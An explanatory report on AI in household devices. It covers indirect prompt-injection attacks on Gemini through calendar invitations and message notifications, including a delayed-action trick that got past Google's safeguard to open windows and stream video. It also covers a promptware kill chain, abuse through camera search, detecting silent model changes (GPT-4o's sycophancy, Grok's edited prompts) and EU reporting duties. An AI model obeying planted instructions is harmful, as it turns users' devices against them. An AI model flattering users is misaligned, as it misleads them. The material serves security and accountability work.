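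### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. When someone asks what is in their calendar, the sequence contains the system prompt, the question and the calendar entries. The provider can label each part, but the model's design does not guarantee that it will treat the entries only as information. If the title of an invitation contains an instruction to turn on the heating, the model may read out the title or follow the instruction.

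Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Attackers typed database commands into forms on websites, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. In 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this attack, but Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the comparison understates the newer problem. A database attack usually affects only the database, while an attack on an assistant can reach everything the assistant controls.

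A user can attack an assistant by typing an instruction directly, but in *indirect* prompt injection the user is the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as outside content influencing the assistant although its source has no right to direct it. The same sentence can therefore be a proper request when the owner types it and an attack when it appears in an invitation, so a filter cannot always judge it by its wording.

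*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only needs to place text where the assistant will read it, which doesn't require access to the victim's phone. If an assistant reads email, calendar entries and messages, and can control lights, heating and video calls, an attacker has nine ways to pair a source of text with an effect. Connecting a door lock adds three more. Assistants that operate a phone's apps are especially exposed because they read the screen again before each tap, according to *Not an A11y* (2026). Planted text therefore has several chances to reach the assistant during a single task.

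People who connect a calendar to an assistant themselves may consider who can add entries to it, but people whose phones come with the connection already made have less reason to. Google suggests on its shop page that customers ask Gemini to read their schedule aloud, an everyday request of the kind that triggered the attacks in the best-known experiment.

### Invitations that opened windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and reported the results to Google in February 2025, six months before publication. Gemini for Home did not exist yet, so the experiment does not show whether the same attacks would work on today's speakers.

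In the main attack, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title and then asked Gemini about upcoming events. Google had tried to prevent this by stopping the part of Gemini that reads calendars from starting the part that controls the home. But the calendar text still reached the main model, which could start either part. The researchers got around Google's restriction by delaying the action until the user's next ordinary reply. Gemini then opened the windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

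On Android phones, they also made Gemini open other apps. They streamed the user's video through Zoom, estimated the user's location, and sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside server. In less intrusive attacks, Gemini read abuse aloud, promoted an investment or deleted a calendar event.

The paper groups 14 scenarios into five classes: corrupting one conversation, corrupting the assistant's long-term memory, misusing the tool that read the planted text, starting another of Gemini's tools, and starting another app. The evidence is weaker for some scenarios than for others. The researchers relied on another person's earlier demonstration for planting false information in long-term memory. They say attackers could build on the email attack to create a worm that spreads by emailing the victim's contacts.

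Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored its impact on money, daily activities, safety and privacy, and used the worst of the four scores. To rate its likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker would need.

| Scenario | Rating | Estimated rating with better safeguards |
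|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False information in memory | Low | Very low |

The paper reports that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but the table has 10 of 14 in that range, or 71%. The published figure matches 11 of 15, probably because the researchers counted video streaming twice, once through the calendar and once through email.

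Most scenarios scored 2.5 out of 3 for likelihood, which counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy an attack is, and is only weak evidence of how often anyone attempts one. The attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address, a computing graduate's skills and less than a day. The consequences also depend on which devices people own, and few homes have phone-controlled windows.

The last column is an estimate, and the researchers did not repeat the attacks after Google's fixes. They assumed five kinds of safeguard and judged that an attacker would then need doctoral-level skill, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge and months of work. Those judgements give a likelihood of 1.17, just under the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores behind that figure would have moved all six "medium" scenarios back to "high".

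Google's fixes included asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling links more strictly, and adding classifiers, programs that try to recognise planted instructions. Its staff tested the fixes by rerunning the original attacks with variations. In its reply to the paper, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on its products.

### Seven stages of an attack

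Brodt, Nassi and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages. They call the planted text *promptware* because it works like malware written in ordinary language.

| Stage | What happens | In the calendar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | Gemini reads the invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its limits should prevent | The delay defeats Google's barrier |
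| Reconnaissance | The model looks for data and tools it can reach | Not used |
| Persistence | The planted text survives the conversation | The invitation stays in the calendar |
| Command and control | The model fetches new instructions from the attacker | Not used |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other apps, devices or people | It spreads from the calendar to the home controls and Zoom |
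| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | A window opens or a video call starts |

An attack can skip stages, as this one did. Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that did. None of the 36 went beyond five.

Many of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to try something more ambitious than the last published attack. The apparent rapid escalation is therefore better evidence of what assistants have made possible than of what criminals do. One case did involve real money. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet to transfer $47,000, but that person messaged the agent directly, and the agent was not a household product.

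The model is still useful for planning defences. If a filter misses the invitation, a separate check can stop Gemini from opening the window. Brodt and colleagues assess about 20 kinds of defence, and each works only at some stages.

### The same effects through a text message

On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google had described its fixes to the researchers, Yair's employer, SafeBreach, reported a way around them. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp could again produce almost all the effects of the calendar attacks. The attack made Gemini treat a user's innocent reply as permission for something else.

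Unlike the calendar attacks, Yair's attack also made Gemini invent messages from the victim's real contacts and store false information and repeating tasks that lasted beyond the conversation. Because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, SafeBreach warns that an attack on a phone could affect the same person's tablet or smart speaker.

Yair used trial and error to work out how one of the new safeguards behaved. The earlier estimate that an attacker would need a cluster of processors and months of work therefore looks optimistic, although Google may not have adopted all five safeguards that the estimate assumed.

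SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* singles out driving as a concern because drivers rely on the assistant's voice. Gemini in GM cars can also read messages aloud, but Yair tested the assistant on Android phones, so the result may not apply to those cars.

Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that better classifiers stopped the attack. The details became public only in June 2026. Keeping a flaw secret until a company has fixed it protects users from copycat attacks, but in this case it meant that for three months owners had no way of knowing they should stop asking Gemini to read their notifications.

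There is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would probably not have applied. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), has "exploited" in its title but describes a discovery by researchers, so someone counting titles could mistake it for an attack on the public.

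TechNadu's *WhatsApp, Slack, SMS Notifications Could Hijack Google Gemini on Android* reports that in early 2026 another flaw let private data leak from Gemini through calendar invitations. Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks that need no request from the user. Their example, which they did not test, is Apple's notification summaries, for which a model reads each message as it arrives.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

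In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. Its researchers searched an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month for phrases typical of such instructions. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The researchers had Gemini sort the matches and checked what remained by hand.

Most of the genuine examples were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. Some website owners were trying to keep AI systems away. A small number of examples aimed to steal data and others to delete a user's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. Google found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.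 The security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of planted instructions on live websites in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

The lack of known victims is mildly reassuring at best, because these searches cover web pages and the attacks on Gemini arrived through private calendars, emails and messages, which outsiders cannot search. Google could look for attacks in its own services. Victims might not report them, since they might notice only that a light had come on and blame a faulty switch.

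### How well the defences work

Attack success rates vary widely between tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which several common strategies each succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts, with roughly 50,000 to 111,000 attempts per strategy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites older tests with success rates above 60%, and rates of 50–80% against coding assistants. These figures are not directly comparable, partly because a competition attracts many clumsy attempts.

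A 3.4% success rate is less safe than it sounds, because an attacker can send many messages for almost nothing. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 messages would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that catches one message will probably catch close copies, but the attacker can also change the wording.

In June 2025 Google described five layers of defence in Gemini: classifiers, reminders to the model to ignore planted instructions, removal of suspicious links, confirmations, and warnings to users. Google wrote that together these force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect, but it does not claim to have solved the problem. SafeBreach considers current defences insufficient as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside text.

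Developers can keep trusted instructions separate from outside text, for example by having a second model handle the outside text. Brodt and colleagues rate this as one of the few defences that can prevent the attack rather than just make it less likely. But it requires a major redesign and makes the assistant less flexible in conversation. Filters are easy to add and barely affect users, but the provider has to keep updating them as attackers adapt.

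Confirmations are a reasonable compromise for actions that could do serious harm. Users won't want to approve every change to the lights, but approving a video call or the opening of a window takes a second. The assistant has to name the action in a way the user will notice, because people easily say "yes" to a voice they trust. Nassi and colleagues also recommend a countdown with a cancel button for some actions, and a simple way to undo an action.

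They advise users to give the assistant as few permissions as possible. Companies could do much of this for them by keeping the link between incoming messages and home controls off until the owner asks for it. Some useful requests would then fail at first, such as turning on the heating when a guest writes that they are on their way. That seems a minor loss, because most households could go years without needing the link.

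### Someone who already has the password

Nassi and colleagues list a spouse among the people who might use a planted invitation to find out where someone is, but a spouse often has easier methods. A person who shares the household's account can ask the assistant directly, and better filters would not prevent this because the request comes from an authorized user.

In a German survey, 175 workers at women's shelters and advice centres estimated that roughly half of the women they had seen in the past four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. According to *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), abusers most often signed in to the women's accounts or used their phones. Trackers and secret monitoring software were far less common. These findings are based on estimates, and people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part, but the survey's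 report concludes that the figures probably understate the problem. Research summarised in *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) also found that partners often spy through shared accounts and that abuse of connected devices mainly involves sound and video.

In November 2026, a Washington appeals court upheld a five-year protection order against a man accused of monitoring his former wife through Alexa, her email and her finances, according to Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026). This risk existed before Alexa+, since listening through a speaker does not require a language model.

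Language models make recordings easier to search. Besides Gemini's camera descriptions and daily summaries, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists a search that accepts ordinary questions. Droid Life (2026) reports that people have been able to ask for the summary by voice since June 2026. The summaries name people the cameras recognise, and the more expensive subscription covers 60 days of recorded events. Google advertises the search as a way to check whether movement in the garden was "your partner" filling the bird feeders or a neighbour passing by. It would work just as well for checking when a partner leaves and returns.

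Suppose a household's cameras record 40 clips of 15 seconds a day. Watching 60 days of them would take 10 hours, which might deter most people, while typing a question takes seconds. Neither the German survey nor the Washington case shows anyone using AI search this way, so the added harm is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Errors could make the harm worse. One reviewer's cameras reported a person in an empty room. This was only a curiosity for the reviewer, but a jealous partner might take such an alert as proof of a visitor.

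People who work in other people's homes have even less control over the AI products there. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in Britain. All of them worried about cameras collecting their personal information and monitoring their work, and AI features and stored records made the surveillance feel more intense. One said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself". Some also saw benefits, including a worker who felt completely secure in a house with more than 20 cameras. Eighteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but they describe people who are never asked for consent when a device is set up.

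If Google recognises a person's voice, it also saves their requests to Gemini for Home in their own account for 18 months by default, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. They can shorten this period or turn saving off. Separate accounts give some protection from others in the home, but not from an abuser who has signed in to the victim's account.

Google could show every adult in a home a record of who has searched the cameras and what they looked for. This would expose some misuse, although an abuser who controls the household account might remove the other adults from it. Victims can already check which devices are signed in to their accounts. But *Digital abuse by partners and family members* advises them to plan for their safety before removing any devices, since an abuser who suddenly loses access is likely to notice.

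## Detecting a change in the model behind a product

In the spring of 2025, the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok began behaving differently under the same names. Users soon noticed because the new behaviour was strange. A subtler change in a smart speaker could go unnoticed for months, since outsiders have few ways to check which model a product is using.

### Flattery in ChatGPT, politics in Grok

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished a day later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favour agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

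Some expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead. None of the checks specifically measured flattery. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was flattering users excessively and even supporting delusions. OpenAI knew of the problem by Sunday 27 April and edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

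The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that users could not tell which version they had, and that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

Grok's answers changed because someone rewrote its instructions. xAI said the edit was made at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a statement quoted by Gizmodo. Grok then answered innocuous questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. xAI explained the change the following night but did not say when it was fixed. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish the system prompt, prevent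 unreviewed edits and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count a third incident that year, which xAI blamed on a bad update. This seems to be the July change behind Grok's antisemitic posts, less than two months after xAI's promises. xAI did publish its prompts, as The Decoder (2025) reports. That helps outsiders spot edits, but they can't confirm that Grok is using the published version.

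Regulators have the same difficulty. In December 2025 reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and both the European Commission and American state attorneys general took action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the fault.

### What model companies disclose

A device maker's software requests a model by name. The name may refer to a *snapshot*, which is one fixed version, or it may be an *alias*, which the model developer can point to a different version at any time.

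Abraham and Bucknall give the example of deepseek-chat, an alias under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek documented ten releases over 19 months. A toymaker that used the alias throughout would have changed its toy's model repeatedly without editing its own software. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, but a parent would have learned of them only if the toymaker told them, whereas Kumma's owners could see a menu of models.

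In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well companies disclose such changes. They asked 29 questions about nine model providers, on topics such as version names, records of changes and the link between safety tests and released models. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
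|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the model answering to its published tests | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety tests, but nobody outside them can verify that the results describe the model people are using. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for models named gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Developers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify it as the version OpenAI tested. Eight of the nine companies keep a public record of changes, mostly of new models and prices, but only two flag changes that matter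 for safety.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven *hosts*, companies that run other developers' models for customers. The same model can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure, for example, runs OpenAI models with default content filters that OpenAI's own developer service does not apply. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any alteration produces a new code. This shows that companies willing to offer better identification have the technical means to do so.

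Testers may also need permission, because six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or public oversight.

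One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. The study used public evidence, so a company that keeps careful private records could still score badly. More importantly for speakers and toys, the study mainly examined the interfaces that developers use. Owners of home assistants often can't find out which model they have, so disclosure to them is probably worse than these scores suggest.

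### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** the model's abilities or refusals shift past a set threshold, or it gains a dangerous new ability. The company must repeat its full evaluation.
- **Drift:** answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold. The company must update its documentation.
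- **Component:** the company changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools. It must disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would suit household products best, because it applies even when nobody has measured a difference in behaviour. It would have covered Google's decision in May 2026 to loosen Gemini's safeguards for adults on home speakers, whether or not the model changed. But companies adjust these components often, and owners would soon ignore frequent notices. A dated log that investigators could consult after a complaint would be more useful.

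The other two triggers depend on where regulators set the thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also warn that a company could keep its model's answers to the official test prompts steady while its answers to other prompts changed, and suggest rotating the test prompts or keeping some secret.

### How outsiders look for changes

An outsider can compare a model's answers on two dates, but a single different answer doesn't prove that the model changed, because answers vary even when the model stays the same.

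The simplest method is to repeat the same test questions and compare the scores. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) did this by hand, running 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models through Anthropic's website. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an undisclosed change to Anthropic's systems, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the failure equally well.

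A second method compares the wording of the answers without marking them right or wrong. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts on both dates. If the wording differs more between the dates than within each date, the model or something around it has probably changed.

The third method uses the probabilities behind the words. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one. Some interfaces give developers the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log probabilities*. Chauvin and colleagues found that they could detect changes by sending the single letter "x", requesting one token in reply, and tracking these numbers:

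1. They collect ten replies from each date and average the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from a reply's list, they use the lowest value in that list.
2. For each token, they take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. The mean of these differences is the test score: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n, where a and b are the averages on the two dates and n is the number of tokens.
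3. They shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times and recalculate S. If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, something has changed.

The shuffling is necessary because log probabilities also vary a little between identical requests, for example when a server handles different traffic alongside them.

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by retraining them slightly, removing parts of them or adding random noise. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

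| Method | Answers per comparison | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions (100 algebra questions) | 2,000 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the wording of answers | 500 | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 20 | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log probabilities could reveal a single step of retraining on one example. Overall, they performed only slightly better than repeated questions, with overlapping margins of error, but they are more than a thousand times cheaper. Cost matters because the monitoring has to continue. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

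They then monitored 189 model services from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download and run. Nobody confirmed these changes. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about earlier changes but would not give details. Nebius did say that it makes changes regularly.

### What the numbers leave out

This method works only where a company returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them. Companies can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, although its own interface still accepted them.

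An alarm can also go off when a model has not become dangerous, because new chips or server software can shift the probabilities without any difference a user would notice. To find out whether the model had become dangerous, a tester would need to follow up with questions about knives, medicines or anything else the product might get wrong.

Some companies provide a signal that a model has changed, but it can be too sensitive to help. OpenAI has returned some answers with a "system fingerprint", a code that developers were supposed to watch for signs of a changed system. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names between March and May 2026, sending the same request each time. Even the steadiest name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, produced 37 different codes, and the alias gpt-4.1 produced 223.

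Many of GPT-4.1's 223 codes may reflect differences between servers that barely affect its answers. Chauvin and colleagues had found no suspected changes in 19 OpenAI services during the previous year, though they set a high bar for reporting one. A toymaker can't use a code that changes constantly to decide when to retest a bear. OpenAI has since marked the code as obsolete.

Ristea and Mavroudis favour a stronger kind of proof called *attestation*. The company would run the model on secure hardware that signs each answer and ties it to a specific model and settings, so an auditor could check the signature without seeing the model. Inspectors can read software numbers from European cars, and attestation would provide something similar for remote servers. It would require the company's cooperation and equipment that does not yet exist at the necessary scale.

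### Testing through a speaker or a toy

A speaker or talking bear returns sound without log probabilities, so testers cannot use the cheapest and most sensitive method, which depends on them. A tester who knows which model a product uses could monitor that model through its developer interface. This would reveal some model changes but miss a new system prompt or a weaker filter in the product. It would also fail if the product used several models or switched to another one.

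A tester can ask repeated questions through a device's microphone by playing recordings, then record the replies and transcribe them. If each exchange takes 30 seconds, collecting the 1,000 answers that the algebra test needs on each date would take a little over eight hours. Comparing the wording would need 250 answers on each date, or about two hours. Wording comparison was the weakest method in the experiments, but those experiments included many tiny changes, and a switch to a different developer's model should be easier to detect.

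A device may also mishear a question, draw on an earlier conversation, or answer differently because of the time of day. Testers should use a fresh account, keep the voice and room the same, and repeat the test on consecutive days to measure normal variation. They also need more than one device, because a fault could affect one household and not its neighbours. Chishti and colleagues cite a fault at Anthropic in August 2025 in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

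If the assistant has an app or website, typing the questions there would be quicker. But the results might not apply to the speaker, because a company can use different models, prompts and filters in each.

Assistant providers can detect a change much more easily because they can record which version gave each answer and run the tests before release. A device maker that buys its assistant from a provider may be little more able to detect a change than a consumer group, unless its contract gives it notice of changes or access to the model. Device makers therefore have a strong reason to negotiate such terms before they put their brand on the product.

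### Why rare faults need so many conversations

Knowing that a model has changed is easier than knowing that it has become more harmful. Suppose an update triples the share of a toy's conversations that include a harmful reply, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A tester following common research standards wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the real rise.

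The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.003. The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. The tester needs about 7,800 conversations with each version, and would expect about 8 harmful replies from the old version and 23 from the new. With much smaller samples, chance could easily hide the difference.

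At ten minutes each, 7,800 conversations would take one toy 54 days, running day and night. A hundred toys could finish in 13 hours, but few consumer groups could afford to buy and run them. The company behind the toy could run the test far more cheaply by sending text straight to its servers.

The tester also needs a way to judge the replies. If an automatic checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would raise about 78 false alarms for the old version alongside the 8 real cases. People could review the flagged conversations by hand. Without that review, the false alarms would obscure much of the difference between versions, and the tester would need around 47,000 conversations with each.

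Timing is an even harder problem for outsiders, who need to test the old version before it disappears and usually don't know when that will be. A group that starts testing after the first complaint can measure the new failure rate but has nothing to compare it with. Companies could solve this by keeping the old version available to testers for a few months after each change.

Large changes are much easier to find. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 50 conversations per version, which a small consumer group can manage. For rarer faults, the provider's records are far more useful. The invented company with 8 million conversations a day would collect 7,800 of them in under a minute and a half. Privacy would limit how it could examine them, especially when the users are children, but it could count complaints and blocked replies for each version without publishing any conversation.

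### When an audit expires

Even a sound audit of a product's model can become outdated. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested this with a fictional investment fund that used language models to decide how much money to give start-ups. Each comparison kept the business pitch the same and varied the founder's name and university. The study made 248,400 requests in three rounds over 13 months.

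Of the four models in the first round, from September 2025, only a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts and found a significantly different overall pattern of bias. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names disappeared.

The evidence is reasonably good for the overall pattern but weak for each bias, because none of the individual changes passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later showed no clear change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation. However, Facchini ran each repeat only once, and the 2025 answers have no record of which model produced them. The results also don't show whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran the model.

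The general preference for elite universities appeared in every model and every round on the main pitch, but its form sometimes changed. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities slightly more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor cut that gap to about €9,000 but funded them far more often. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. An auditor could make the same mistake with a toy that stopped explaining how to light matches but more often told users where to find them.

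Auditors can't rely on much warning either. Facchini found that companies promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and that none of their standard contracts guarantees a stable model. In the two cases where the study could compare promised and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months and gave three. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor while keeping the old name, and announced this only in its release notes.

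Facchini recommends auditing a company's successive models as a group, recording the exact version with every answer, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. For toys and speakers, recording the version and repeating the audit matter most, because a new filter or system prompt can make a product more dangerous even if every model in the group passed its audit. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, add that companies should test each update on both a fixed set of questions and a new set, and report severe failures separately so that a good average can't hide them.

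Until companies have to announce every change, a consumer group could ask each product a short set of questions every week and run the full tests only when the answers shift. If the group used the usual 5% significance level to detect a shift, a product that never changed would still set off two or three false alarms a year. A 1% level would cut that to about one every two years, but the group would miss more real changes.

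## Who has to be told when built-in AI causes harm

A company that sells a talking toy or runs a home assistant often learns of harm before outsiders do, through complaints or its own records. European and American laws sometimes require it to tell an authority, mostly after a serious injury, a security attack or something close to a catastrophe. None of these duties clearly applied to Kumma's answers, the Grok conversation in Toronto, Apple's false headlines or the calendar attack on Gemini.

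### Accidents and dangerous products in the EU

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. Under Article 20, a manufacturer must report any accident in which its product caused a death or serious harm to health, including temporary injuries and chronic illness (European Union, 2026, consolidated text). It must report "without undue delay" once it knows of the accident, but there is no fixed deadline in days. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so the device maker has this duty even if another company runs the assistant.

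The report must give the product's type and identification number and, if known, the circumstances of the accident. Authorities can ask for more, but the manufacturer does not have to volunteer which language model the product was using or when it last changed. Reports about two otherwise identical toy bears running different models could therefore look the same.

A manufacturer also has duties before anyone gets hurt. If it has reason to believe its product is dangerous, it must immediately fix the danger, warn consumers and inform the authorities. Toys, phones and wireless speakers have their own EU safety laws with similar duties. Online marketplaces must also report dangerous products they know about. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) give the example of a marketplace that learns from the press that a doll contains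 banned chemicals. A marketplace that read PIRG's findings on what the toy bear Kumma said about knives might also have to report the bear, if such answers make a toy dangerous.

Companies file these reports on a website called the Safety Business Gateway. Each company can see only its own reports, and each national authority can see only those sent to its country. Parents and researchers cannot read or file reports there. The public learns of a danger when the manufacturer issues a warning or the authorities publish an alert.

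Manufacturers must also investigate safety complaints and keep an internal register of them. Authorities can request the complaints about a risky product, but they first need some reason to ask. These complaints may be their best way to learn of harmful conversations that injured nobody.

### Attacks on connected products

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security problems under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, more than a year before most of the law applies (European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024)). They must report severe security incidents and any *actively exploited vulnerability*, meaning a weakness that reliable evidence shows an attacker has used without permission.

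The European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires the manufacturer to notify a national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited weakness, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the reports are not public.

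This duty covers products sold years ago, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited weaknesses and can report voluntarily when unsure whether an event qualifies.

The law is less clear on prompt injection. A manufacturer could argue that following planted instructions is a general limitation of language models and not a vulnerability in its product. That argument would be hard to sustain if a criminal had used instructions in a calendar invitation to open someone's windows.

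### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but no system is legally high-risk yet. The classification rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* set these later dates in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late.

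Once the rules apply, a provider will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died. The limit is two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for some violations that affect people in several countries. The provider normally reports to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened, and the article does not require anyone to publish the report (European Commission's *Article 73*).

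Serious incidents include serious harm to health or property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a psychological illness as serious if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. If a toy upset a child for an evening, the child's distress would not meet that standard.

Most household assistants will probably never count as high-risk. AI can qualify as a safety component of a product, but Regulation 2026/1744 excludes AI intended only for user assistance or convenience. The draft guidance lists toys among the products covered and excludes motor vehicles. A toy's chatbot isn't meant to prevent accidents, so it would probably count as high-risk only if the AI system was itself the toy and the toy needed an outside assessment before sale. A toymaker could dispute both points.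 Toys of a type already on sale in August 2028 will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

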